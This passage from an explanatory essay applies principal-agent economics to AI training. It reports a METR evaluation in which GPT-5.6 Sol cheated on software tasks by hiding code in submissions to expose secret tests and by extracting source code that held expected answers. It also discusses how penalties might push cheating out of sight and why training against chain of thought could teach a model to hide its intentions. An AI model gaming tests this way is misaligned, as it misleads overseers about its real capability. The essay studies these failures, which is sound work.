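| Just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |

Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer choose how informative the attribute could be. If at most a third of patients need treatment and she puts intermediate weight on the worst case, she should use attributes that could prove a patient needs treatment but never rule it out. Some of the patients a hostile AI singles out would then need the treatment.

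Like the KL penalty, Fudenberg and Liang's limits restrict how far the AI can move decisions away from a default, and the designer doesn't have to foresee how it might misbehave. The penalty works only if training succeeds in shaping the AI, while the limits hold even for an AI that no reward can influence. But the limits apply to a single decision in which the designer can check the AI's report against reliable data, and most tasks for which developers train language models offer no such check.

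### When the score itself is in dispute

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported a result that depended largely on how unforeseen actions were treated. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

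METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. They come from an evaluation, but a designer who used the same tests as a training reward would face the same choice. If the reward counted only passed tests, a stolen answer would earn the same reward as a correct solution.

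She could penalize the cheating she detects, but the program might then learn to cheat in ways she can't detect. METR sees it as a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and says it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of teachers' pay likewise implies that it can be better to leave something measurable out of the contract.
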